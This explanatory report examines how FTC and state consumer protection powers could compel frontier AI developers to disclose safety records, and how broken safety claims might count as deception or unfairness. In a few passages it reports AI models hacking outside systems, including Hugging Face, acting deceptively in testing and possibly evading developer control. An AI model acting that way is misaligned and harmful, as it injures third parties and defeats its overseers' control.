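# What consumer protection investigations can reveal about frontier AI development

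## What are consumer protection powers, and why do they apply to AI developers?

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The FTC is the US federal agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law across most industries. Outsiders had only recently learned of some of those incidents, so it matters how much an agency that usually pursues businesses such as robocallers and car dealers can learn about what happens inside an AI company.

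Consumer protection law forbids businesses from cheating or needlessly harming their customers. Agencies that enforce it need evidence, so legislatures have given them powers to investigate as well as to sue. An agency can order a business to produce documents, answer written questions and send staff to testify under oath, often long before anyone files a lawsuit. In the United States, the FTC holds these powers federally, and each state's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, holds similar ones.

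Most of the FTC's consumer work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce and names no industry or technology. In a 1980 letter to two senators that set out its policy on unfairness, the FTC recalled that Congress had chosen not to list forbidden practices because any list would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Congress passed the original act in 1914 and added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and the same words apply to a company that sells chatbot subscriptions in 2026. The exceptions in the FTC's summary of its authority include banks, insurance companies, airlines and non-profits, but none is for software or AI. The non-profit exception would probably cover a charity that trained models and gave them away, but not a company that sells access to them for profit.

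AI developers do not need the FTC's approval to train or release a model. In an overview of its powers, FTC (2025), the agency describes investigating companies, bringing cases against them, and writing rules against unfair or deceptive practices that are already prevalent. The closest thing to advance permission in the overview is the requirement that companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait before closing the deal. The overview describes nothing comparable for products. The FTC generally needs "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law before it brings a case. In the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the agency likens itself to "a cop on the beat for our markets".

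State attorneys general enforce similar laws. *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority* (Horton, 2025) recounts how the FTC concluded in the 1960s that it could not protect consumers without parallel work by the states, and in 1967 helped produce a model statute on which the states based their own. Lawyers call these "little FTC" statutes. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's guide *Consumer Protection 101*, some cover misleading or unconscionable conduct as well as unfair and deceptive conduct, and some carry criminal penalties. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general to enforce its statute, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) notes, and attorneys general do not need the FTC's permission to open a case. Voters in forty-three states elect theirs directly. On the day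 the FTC sent its demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Deception and unfairness

An act or practice violates Section 5 if it is deceptive or unfair. A company can fail one of these tests without failing the other.

Deception has three elements, which the FTC set out in a policy statement, FTC (1983). First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. Suppose a car dealer advertises a low price and then charges buyers hundreds or thousands of dollars more at the dealership. The advertisement misleads, a sensible shopper would believe it, and price affects the choice of a car. The FTC and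 Maryland's attorney general alleged that Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of dealerships, did this, and they secured a court order against it in April 2026.

To establish deception, the FTC has to show only that people were likely to be misled, not that anyone was. It presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material. A company is not responsible for unreasonable misreadings of its claims, or for obvious boasting that no ordinary customer takes seriously. A bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, for example. Leaving out information that would have helped consumers is not always deceptive. The usual problem is a claim that misleads because the company left out a fact that qualifies it. A developer that publishes confident statements about safety therefore takes on more legal exposure than one that says little. Saying little is not a complete defence,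 though, because the FTC has also found it deceptive to sell hazardous products without adequate disclosure.

Unfairness does not require a false statement at all. Under section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, an act or practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
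- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The classic example is a furnace company whose servicemen took apart people's home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the householders agreed to buy services or replacement parts. The householders stood to lose money, they could not easily refuse while their furnaces were in pieces, and nobody gained anything that would make up for the harm.

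AI cases could depend on how likely an injury has to be. In its 1980 letter, the FTC ruled out "trivial or merely speculative harms", but said that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough and that a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial. One of its examples was a company that gave away razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. A developer facing an unfairness claim over a dangerous model would say that the harm is speculative, and the agency would want to argue that the model, like the razor blades, creates a significant risk of concrete harm.

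In 1980 the FTC thought that a clear public policy could sometimes settle an unfairness case without separate proof of injury. Congress mostly ended that approach in 1994, when it wrote the three conditions into the statute and allowed public policy as evidence but not as the primary basis for a finding. An FTC lawyer therefore cannot win an unfairness case just by showing that a developer ignored good safety policy; the lawyer must connect the lapse to an injury. The agency has also deferred to bodies with more suitable expertise, as when it declined to write a disclosure rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies were already studying the safety of the chemicals.

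### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers know much about them that nobody else does, including some of their dangers. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. With a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. These documents are useful to outsiders, but the developer runs the tests, writes the documents and decides how much detail to include.

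Frameworks are mostly about catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or comparably severe damage. California's legislature gave the term an exact meaning in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law that makes large developers publish frameworks and report serious incidents. In the text of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, storage of or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

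- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The single-incident condition also contrasts oddly with the FTC's idea of substantial injury. Taking a few dollars from each of ten million people is a standard consumer protection case but not a catastrophe under SB 53. A model that escapes its developer's control might be a catastrophic risk before any consumer has lost money.

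SB 53 also defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Outsiders can estimate that number, but the developer has the records. The legislature evidently saw this difficulty, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

Anyone with an account can test how a released model behaves, but only the company can say what data it was trained on, which behaviour the training rewarded, and what staff changed after an early version did something alarming. Evaluation results are slightly more public than these training details because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must keep the unredacted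 information for five years, so an investigator could request it.

There are also incident records, the logs and internal reviews that show what went wrong and when staff noticed. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) placed the FTC's investigation amid scrutiny of security incidents previously unknown to the public. According to Curi, unreleased models had hacked websites or taken deceptive or aggressive steps during testing. An unreleased model is one that a developer trains, tests or uses internally but has not offered to customers. Such models are among the hardest things for outsiders to learn about, because they have no product to try and often no system card to read. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on a new model when they make it available to third parties. Before then, they report only to the state. Large developers send it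 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. The law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests.

Internal disagreement is recorded less neatly, in emails, chat threads and comments on draft documents, where an engineer may have written that a safeguard did not work or that a test was too easy. No transparency law requires companies to disclose these records, and companies have good reason to keep them private. The records can still be decisive in a deception case, because the FTC treats a stated opinion as actionable if the speaker did not honestly hold it, and the best evidence of what a company's leaders believed about a model is what their staff told them.

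The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for AI-specific rules, also argued in AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that governments cannot track the risks of frontier AI unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the dangers. California's legislature partly agreed, finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

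### Five routes out of the company

Whistleblowers, journalists and laws like SB 53 all bring some of this information out. Consumer protection law adds five routes of its own:

- A civil investigative demand (CID) is a legally enforceable order, much like a subpoena, with which the FTC can make a company produce documents, answer written questions or testify before any lawsuit exists.
- A Section 6(b) order makes a company file a special report on its business and practices, and the FTC can issue one for a study without suspecting anyone of a violation.
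- A state demand is an attorney general's version of the CID, and Horton reports that all fifty states' attorneys general issue them.
- Court discovery begins after someone sues, and lets each side obtain documents and sworn testimony from the other under a judge's supervision.
- A consent order is a settlement that binds a company to stated duties, often for many years and without a trial, and those duties can include regular reports to the agency on how the company is complying.

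The routes differ in who can start them, how much suspicion they require, and where the information ends up. For frontier AI, the last difference matters most, so any assessment of these routes has to cover both whether an agency can compel the information and who gets to see it.

An FTC investigation can reveal information to very few people. These investigations are ordinarily non-public, and the agency does not usually confirm that one exists. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the current investigation to the summer, while the agency acknowledged it only about two weeks before the October demands became news. Section 46 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2011) bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and a developer will want nearly everything it hands over to be treated as such.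 The agency may share this material with other federal, state and foreign law enforcement bodies that promise to keep it confidential. The FTC could therefore obtain an evaluation log that shows a model helping with a biological weapon and share it with a state attorney general's office without any independent biologist seeing it.

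## How does the FTC force a company to hand over internal information?

In a consumer protection investigation, the FTC can compel information only by issuing a civil investigative demand (CID). It also has tools such as subpoenas and orders that give its staff access to a company's files, but its rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 16*, reserve those for other work, such as antitrust cases. Congress created the CID in 1980, and section 57b-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the procedure. It starts with a resolution by the agency's commissioners and can end with a federal judge holding a company in contempt. At several points in between, the company can bargain, object or refuse, and the FTC cannot punish a refusal itself.

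### The resolution behind a demand

FTC staff need a commissioner to sign each CID, and the commissioner cannot delegate the signature. The commissioner acts under a resolution that the commissioners have passed. Some resolutions concern a single company, while omnibus resolutions cover a whole subject and can be used by staff for years.

The FTC has had an omnibus resolution covering AI since 21 November 2023. The commissioners approved it by three votes to none for ten years, according to Orrick's *FTC approves measures for compulsory process use for AI-related products and services* (2023). It covers non-public investigations of products and services that use AI, are claimed to be made by AI, or are claimed to detect it. The FTC had already passed a resolution on unfair or deceptive practices involving algorithms in September 2021, as JD Supra notes. Until November 2033, investigators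 who want an AI developer's records need one commissioner's signature but no new vote.

Each CID must also state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. Under the FTC's rules, a copy of the resolution is enough to tell a company the purpose of an investigation. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a case described below, the FTC had attached a generic ten-year resolution that covered violations of any law it enforces. The D.C. Circuit judges who issued an order in the case thought it unlikely that this met the statutory duty. The AI resolution is narrower because it names a subject, but commissioners voting in 2023 could not have described what a particular developer did in 2026. An FTC lawyer who expects a company to challenge a CID would do well to describe the suspected conduct in the CID itself.

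### Who can receive a demand, and what it can ask for

The FTC can serve a CID on any person it has reason to believe may have relevant information, even if it does not suspect that person of anything. In the statute, "person" means individuals, partnerships, companies, associations and other legal entities. A contractor who tested a model, a cloud provider that stored the logs or an engineer who has since resigned could therefore each receive a CID as a witness.

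Non-profits can also receive civil investigative demands (CIDs). They are mostly exempt from Section 5, but the CID section uses the broader word "person". Media Matters for America, a non-profit that monitors news media, argued that the FTC had no authority to send it a demand (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). The courts that ruled for it did so on other grounds. A non-profit that evaluates models for a developer would have a weaker argument, at least if the FTC were investigating the developer and wanted the evaluator only as a witness.

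The FTC can serve a demand on a recipient outside the United States, and the federal trial court in Washington can enforce it as far as constitutional due process allows. In May 2025 the agency demanded 29 categories of documents from the Global Disinformation Index, a London organisation that rates news sites, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

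A CID can require any combination of four things:

- **Documents**, including emails, chat messages, test logs and data in any electronic form.
- **Tangible things**, such as a laptop or a hard drive. Congress added these in 1994.
- **Written reports and answers to questions**, which can oblige a company to compile information that it has never put in one place.
- **Oral testimony**, in a closed session that investigators record and transcribe.

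The rules also let the FTC demand documents, electronic media and other objects for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are data on a disk, so a literal reading of the rule would allow the FTC to demand the weights of an unreleased model and test it. A developer would probably resist this demand harder than any other, and a court might not enforce it, because the people who wrote the rule in 2012 were presumably thinking of hard drives.

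The requirement that the company answer under oath is more useful in ordinary practice. Someone who knows the facts must swear that the company has handed over everything the demand covers. The company must answer each question separately and fully, or state its reason for objecting. If the FTC wants testimony from the company as a whole, the company must choose people to speak for it, and they must testify to whatever the company knows or could reasonably find out. Their answers bind the company. A developer therefore cannot avoid questions about why a safety test failed by sending an executive who does not know.

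### Bargaining and the petition to quash

Within 14 days of receiving a CID, the company must meet FTC staff to discuss how it will comply. It has to bring people who understand its records, including someone who knows how to search its electronic systems. Demands often start out very broad, and the two sides narrow them at this meeting. According to the FTC's guidance to recipients, staff may agree in writing to limit requests or extend the deadline.

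The agency designed the process to stop companies from using these talks to stall. The Federal Register's *Rules of Practice* (2012) describes the FTC's proposals to make extensions depend on continued progress and to hear objections only from companies that had engaged in "meaningful" discussions. The talks can still last a long time. The FTC served NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, in May 2025. By the time NewsGuard filed a formal objection in January 2026, it had, by its own account, handed over more than 41,000 pages and taken part in at least ten working sessions.

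That formal objection is a petition to limit or quash the demand. The company must file it within 20 days of service, or before the material is due if that is sooner, unless officials grant more time. The petition is limited to 5,000 words and, barring extraordinary circumstances, to points the company already raised with staff. The commissioners then have 40 days to rule. Meanwhile, the company's deadline is paused for the parts of the demand it challenged, but it must comply with the rest on time.

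When a company petitions against a demand, the FTC, which issued the demand, also decides whether it was proper. The petition and the ruling become public, except for any passages the FTC agrees to keep confidential. A developer that wants to keep an investigation secret therefore has a strong reason to settle its differences with FTC staff in private. As a result, outsiders learn most about the investigations that companies resist. For example, the Endocrine Society, a medical association, attached the FTC's demand to its 2026 petition, so anyone can read what the agency asked for.

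### Why courts usually side with the FTC

If a company still refuses, the FTC's General Counsel can ask a federal district court to order compliance. The company risks punishment, for contempt of court, only if it disobeys that order. Because an unenforced demand carries no penalty, the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927) that a recipient normally cannot sue to have it struck down. It has to wait until the FTC goes to court to raise its objections.

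Judges then apply the test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were obeying an earlier court decree on pricing, and the producers refused. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that a court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that nobody is violating it.

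Later decisions made the test even easier for the FTC to meet. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a dispute over natural gas records, the D.C. Circuit described the judge's role as strictly limited and put the burden of showing undue hardship on the companies. In *FTC v. Invention Submission* (1992), a firm that sold services to amateur inventors resisted handing over financial information. The same court held that the agency need not tie each request to a particular theory of how the firm broke the law.

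Courts do not apply a strict test of relevance because an investigator does not yet know what the evidence will show, and such a test would require the FTC to prove its case before it could collect the evidence for it. A company that thinks it has done nothing wrong can say so later, if the agency sues. But a company with a good defence may spend a great deal on lawyers before any judge considers that defence. FTC staff acknowledged this problem in a comment to another agency, arguing that because courts defer to agencies, agencies must restrain themselves. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group critical of agency power, says courts rarely refuse to enforce an administrative subpoena in the ordinary course.

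### What a company can legitimately refuse

Judges decide whether a request is relevant by comparing it with the purpose the FTC stated in its resolution, so a vague resolution helps the agency on relevance even if it causes problems over notice. The 2023 AI resolution is about "products and services", so a developer might argue that an unreleased model is neither and that the FTC can't demand records of tests on it. I doubt this argument would succeed where the FTC is investigating claims about the developer's safety practices in general, because what happened to unreleased models bears directly on whether those claims were true. The argument would be stronger if the demand concerned a research project unrelated to anything the company sells or says in public.

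In 2017 the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau had described its investigation too vaguely. Like the FTC, the bureau must identify the conduct it suspects. An agency can often fix this problem by issuing a more specific demand.

A company that objects to an FTC demand as too burdensome has to show, under *Texaco*, that compliance threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. Expense and inconvenience are not enough. A small contractor might be able to show this, but a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would struggle, particularly if its evaluation results are already in a searchable database. The developer could still persuade FTC staff to accept samples instead of millions of automated test transcripts.

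**Privilege.** Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related doctrine protects work that lawyers do in preparation for litigation. A company that claims either protection must give the FTC a log of every item it withholds, with the item's date, authors and recipients, and the facts that justify the claim. It can withhold only the protected parts of a document. Telling a lawyer about a fact does not make the fact privileged, so the FTC can still ask about a failed safety test. But it might not be able to obtain a review of the failure that the company's lawyers commissioned because they expected a lawsuit.

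### Media Matters and retaliation for speech

Recipients have recently had the most success with a different argument, that the FTC issued a demand to punish them for protected speech. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that Elon Musk's social network X was showing companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent it demands, which courts blocked as likely retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC, under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, demanded Media Matters' records, including those on its editorial methods and budgets, and documents from its litigation with X. The FTC said it was investigating whether groups had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts.

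Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to enforce the demand, and on 15 August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction blocking it. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the injunction during its appeal, but the court refused on 23 October by two votes to one. The majority held that the usual duty to wait probably did not apply because the demand was already doing harm: partners had stopped talking to Media Matters, and its staff were avoiding some stories. As evidence of retaliation, the majority cited the demand's breadth, its lack of a stated legal basis, the earlier state demands, and Ferguson's public promises to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left". He had also hired staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters.

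Judge Justin Walker dissented. The demand was one of seventeen in the same investigation, and the record contained no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker before the investigation began. The majority stressed that its ruling was preliminary and that the facts were unusual.

There was no final ruling. On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand, saying it no longer needed the information because of a settlement with three advertising agencies. Media Matters said the agency was trying to avoid losing the appeal. The two sides then settled, and the case ended on 4 May. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC agreed never to reissue the demand or send the group a substantially similar one.

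Other organisations have since made the same argument with some success. On 7 May, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked FTC demands to the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) because they were probably retaliation for the groups' positions on gender-affirming care, according to *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The FTC withdrew both in June. The Supreme Court has also ruled, in a case about a state's demand for a charity's donor records, that a demand can injure the recipient's speech rights before any court enforces it. But in August the Ninth Circuit sided with the Justice Department in a subpoena dispute because the recipient had not met its "heavy burden" of showing an improper purpose, according to *Split 9th Circuit Gives DOJ Win In Gender-Affirming Care Subpoena Dispute* (Mealey's,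 2026).

An AI developer that had publicly criticised the government could argue that the FTC's demand was retaliation. It would need evidence that the criticism caused the demand, and the FTC could answer that it would have investigated a serious safety incident anyway. Even if the developer won, the FTC might still be able to pursue it. In *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), government lawyers pointed out that the WPATH injunction barred the FTC from enforcing one demand but left it free to continue investigating and to sue.

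### Trade secrets and confidentiality

A company cannot refuse to hand over information just because it is secret. The FTC's rules let it withhold only material covered by a privilege, the protection for lawyers' work or a statutory exemption, and it must produce everything else unredacted. If secrecy were a valid reason to refuse, a company could defeat an investigation by marking its most incriminating documents "confidential". Congress instead protected trade secrets by limiting what the FTC may do with them once it has them.

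Section 57b-2 sets out most of those limits. An official called a custodian takes charge of the material, and in general only authorised FTC staff may examine it without the company's consent. The public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. If the FTC disagrees with a company's decision to mark something confidential and wants to release it, the FTC must give the company at least ten days' notice, and the company can ask a court to block the release. Under a separate section, an FTC employee who discloses information without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

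Despite this protection, the FTC can share the material with other law enforcement bodies, use it in court, and give it to Congress. In court, the company has to ask the judge to seal anything sensitive. If a congressional committee asks for documents that a company has marked confidential, the FTC must tell the company immediately, but the statute gives the company no veto, and the committee is not bound by the agency's confidentiality duties. For frontier AI, a congressional request may be the most realistic way for records from a CID to become public without a lawsuit.

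Some evaluation records are dangerous as well as commercially valuable, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Under the statute, the custodian inspects and copies documents at the company's main place of business unless the two sides agree on another location. A developer could reasonably ask investigators to read such transcripts on its premises and take away only what they need.

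### How a Section 6(b) order differs

The FTC uses Section 6(b) orders, issued under section 46 of title 15, to study whole industries. On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a study of personalised pricing and pay (FTC, 2026). The agency may not use a 6(b) order in place of a CID once it is investigating unfair or deceptive conduct, but it may open an investigation based on what a study finds.

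The FTC often limits these studies to nine companies because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, an agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, and clearance takes months. The studies are slow even without this step. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A civil investigative demand (CID) can bring in its first documents within weeks, because investigators want evidence from one company and don't need comparable answers.

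The two tools also differ in what the public sees. A 6(b) study usually ends in a published report, though the FTC has to leave out trade secrets and often combines companies' answers so that readers cannot tell which company gave which answer. A CID investigation may end in a detailed public complaint against a named company, or the FTC may close it without a public statement.

Unlike a CID, a study order has a penalty built in. A company that fails to file its report becomes liable for a daily fine 30 days after the FTC sends it a notice of default. Congress set the fine at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars. The government has to sue to collect it, and a large AI developer would barely notice the cost. A judge who finds a company in contempt over a CID can set a fine large enough to matter to it.

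### A worked example

Suppose the FTC suspects a developer of exaggerating the safety of one of its models and demands the results of every evaluation of that model, including tests on early versions that the developer never released. The developer and the dates below are invented. The intervals up to March follow the statute and the rules, but the later ones are guesses because judges have no deadline.

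- **12 January 2027:** The FTC serves the CID, which a commissioner has signed under the 2023 AI resolution. The material is due on 12 February.
- **26 January:** This is the last day for the first meeting with staff. The developer brings the engineer who runs its evaluation database, and staff agree in writing to take samples of the longest automated tests.
- **29 January:** The developer files a petition to quash, three days before the deadline. It argues that results from unreleased versions are irrelevant because nobody could buy those versions. The petition becomes public.
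- **12 February:** The developer hands over the results for the released version, with a sworn certificate and a log of anything it has withheld as privileged.
- **10 March:** The commissioners reject the petition on the last day allowed and set a new deadline of 24 March for the remaining results.
- **14 April:** The developer has not complied, so the FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand.
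- **30 June:** The judge applies *Morton Salt*. The early results could show what the developer knew when it made its safety claims, so they are reasonably relevant, and the judge orders the developer to produce them within 14 days. From then on, refusing is contempt.

The Endocrine Society's case resembles the first part of this timetable. The FTC's *In the Matter of Civil Investigative Demand to Endocrine Society* (2026) dates the demand to 15 January 2026, and the society filed its petition on 10 February. Law360's *Endocrine Society v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026) lists news of the FTC's refusal six weeks later, on 24 March.

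The developer in the example could appeal the judge's order and ask to withhold the documents in the meantime, which might add many months. It could not delete them during that time, because it must preserve evidence until the FTC tells it that the investigation is over or a year has passed since staff last wrote to it.

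## When does a safety failure or a broken safety promise break consumer protection law?

The developer in the worked example had to hand over its early test results only because the FTC was investigating deception. If the agency had been investigating a leak of customers' data, a judge might well have found the same results irrelevant. The legal theory that FTC lawyers choose therefore strongly affects which records they can get.

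An FTC lawyer who suspects that a developer misled people about safety will want test results, drafts of the system card and messages between the people who ran the tests and the people who described them. In an unfairness case, where the suspicion is that careless practices injured someone, the lawyer will want incident logs and evidence of what better precautions would have cost. In July 2026 the FTC proposed another kind of deception case, against companies that secretly train models to pursue aims users do not expect. It would want the training instructions in such a case.

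### Safety claims as representations

The system card fits the test for deception better than any other safety document that developers publish. It comes out with a product and mostly describes tests the developer has already run. If a developer writes that a model failed every simulated cyberattack when it completed three of them, the developer has made a false express claim about safety, and the FTC presumes that such claims matter to buyers.

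The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for its factual claims. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, Workado claimed to have built the tool on a broad range of writing, but had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model mainly to classify academic work. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making unsupported claims. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports "no meaningful risk" after a test too small to detect the risk could be breaking consumer protection law even if its model is harmless.

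A safety framework is harder to fit into the law of deception because it consists largely of promises about the future, and a company that breaks a promise may have originally intended to keep it. However, the FTC has brought deception cases since the late 1990s against companies that broke their privacy policies. It treats a published policy as a continuing claim about how the company behaves. A developer that keeps a framework on its website while its staff don't follow it seems to be in much the same position.

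The White House commitments are further still from an advertisement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out, each company committed itself to four layers of control:

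- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

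Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless thinks the FTC can enforce the commitments. He is probably right in principle, because a promise does not have to be legally binding to mislead someone. The signers also wrote that they would develop the technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", so it would be awkward for them to argue that they were speaking only to the president.

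The harder problem for the FTC is the wording of the companies' promises. There is no measurable standard for "robust" controls. Even the passage on hacking commits the companies only to controls meant to prevent it, so a later break-in would be evidence of a broken promise but not proof. The promise to use an outside auditor is much easier to check. If a signer that had never hired one told customers in 2027 that it followed the accord, the FTC would have a simple case.

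Few people expect the accord to do much alone. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, according to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, dismissed the accord, calling big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure", and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC contends in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, broke earlier voluntary AI pledges, and concludes that states need to legislate.

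### A promise to hold back a model

Suppose a developer, again an invented one, publishes a framework promising not to release any model that crosses a certain threshold unless outside testers have first approved its safeguards. A model crosses the threshold if it more than doubles a novice's chance of completing a set of planning tasks relevant to biological weapons. In March 2027 the developer's staff test a new model. Of 40 novices with ordinary internet access, 8 complete the tasks. Of 40 who also have the model, 18 do. The success rate with the model is 45%, 2.25 times the 20% without it. In April the developer releases the model without calling in outside testers, and writes in the system card that the model "remains below" its threshold.

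That sentence is an express claim about safety, and a reader would take it to mean that the model had passed. The developer could try to show that its subscribers, who mostly want help with emails and code, do not care about biological weapons when they choose a chatbot. A court might accept that for some subscribers, but it would be less likely to accept it for a university or hospital whose staff had read the system card before buying.

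The developer's best defence is that the test did not establish that the model had crossed the line, because with only 40 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.6 times. This is correct, but the same uncertainty means the developer had no good basis for writing that the model was below the line, and the FTC would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

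The FTC would want the plan that staff wrote before the test, the raw results, any repeat results, and each draft of the system card. A second test that came out at 1.8 would look respectable if staff had always planned to run two, but much worse if a manager had ordered it after seeing the first result.

Without the sentence in the system card, the developer has broken its framework but has made no new false statement. The FTC would have to argue that the framework was a continuing claim on which customers relied in April. That argument is reasonable but weaker, particularly because hardly any subscribers read a long technical policy. The developer would say that nobody can be misled by a document they have never opened. The FTC could answer that few people read privacy policies either, and that when a company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member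 of that group would understand it. Corporate buyers with security departments do read these documents.

Suppose instead that the developer raises the threshold from two times to three in late March and announces the change. Customers who sign up in April have no grounds for complaint, but someone who paid for a year in January might. The closest precedent I'd point to is a privacy case from 2004, when the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, after the company loosened its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. But Gateway's customers had handed over their own data in reliance on the promise, whereas a later model that is more dangerous to the world at large does not obviously leave a January subscriber worse off.

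A developer has therefore mostly protected itself against a deception claim if it openly weakens its promises before doing what they ruled out, writes only that it "aims to" manage severe risks, or candidly warns that its model might help to make a weapon and sells the model anyway. None of this reduces the danger. An agency can address dangerous conduct through its unfairness authority, which Congress gave it for that purpose, rather than by stretching deception to cover it.

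### Unfairness and agents that break into other systems

In 2026, several developers' AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) got into outside companies' systems during tests. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Prosecutors would struggle with such cases. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who argued that hacking laws do not extend easily to autonomous agents, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. The unfairness test does not require intentional access by a person. An FTC lawyer would describe the unfair practice as something like running a model capable of hacking without reliably isolating it from the internet. Of the unfairness test's three conditions, the first, substantial injury to consumers,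 would be the hardest to show.

**Is a hacked company a consumer?** The FTC has long protected small businesses as buyers. DiResta recounts its case against Air AI, which allegedly misled entrepreneurs and small firms about what they would earn from its products. The case ended in a proposed order with an $18 million judgment. A hacked company, though, has bought nothing from the developer. The closest precedent is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that the operators of a website for creating and sending cheques had acted unfairly. Fraudsters had used the site to draw on strangers' bank accounts. Many of the victims had never used it, and the court counted the time they spent getting their money back as part of the injury.

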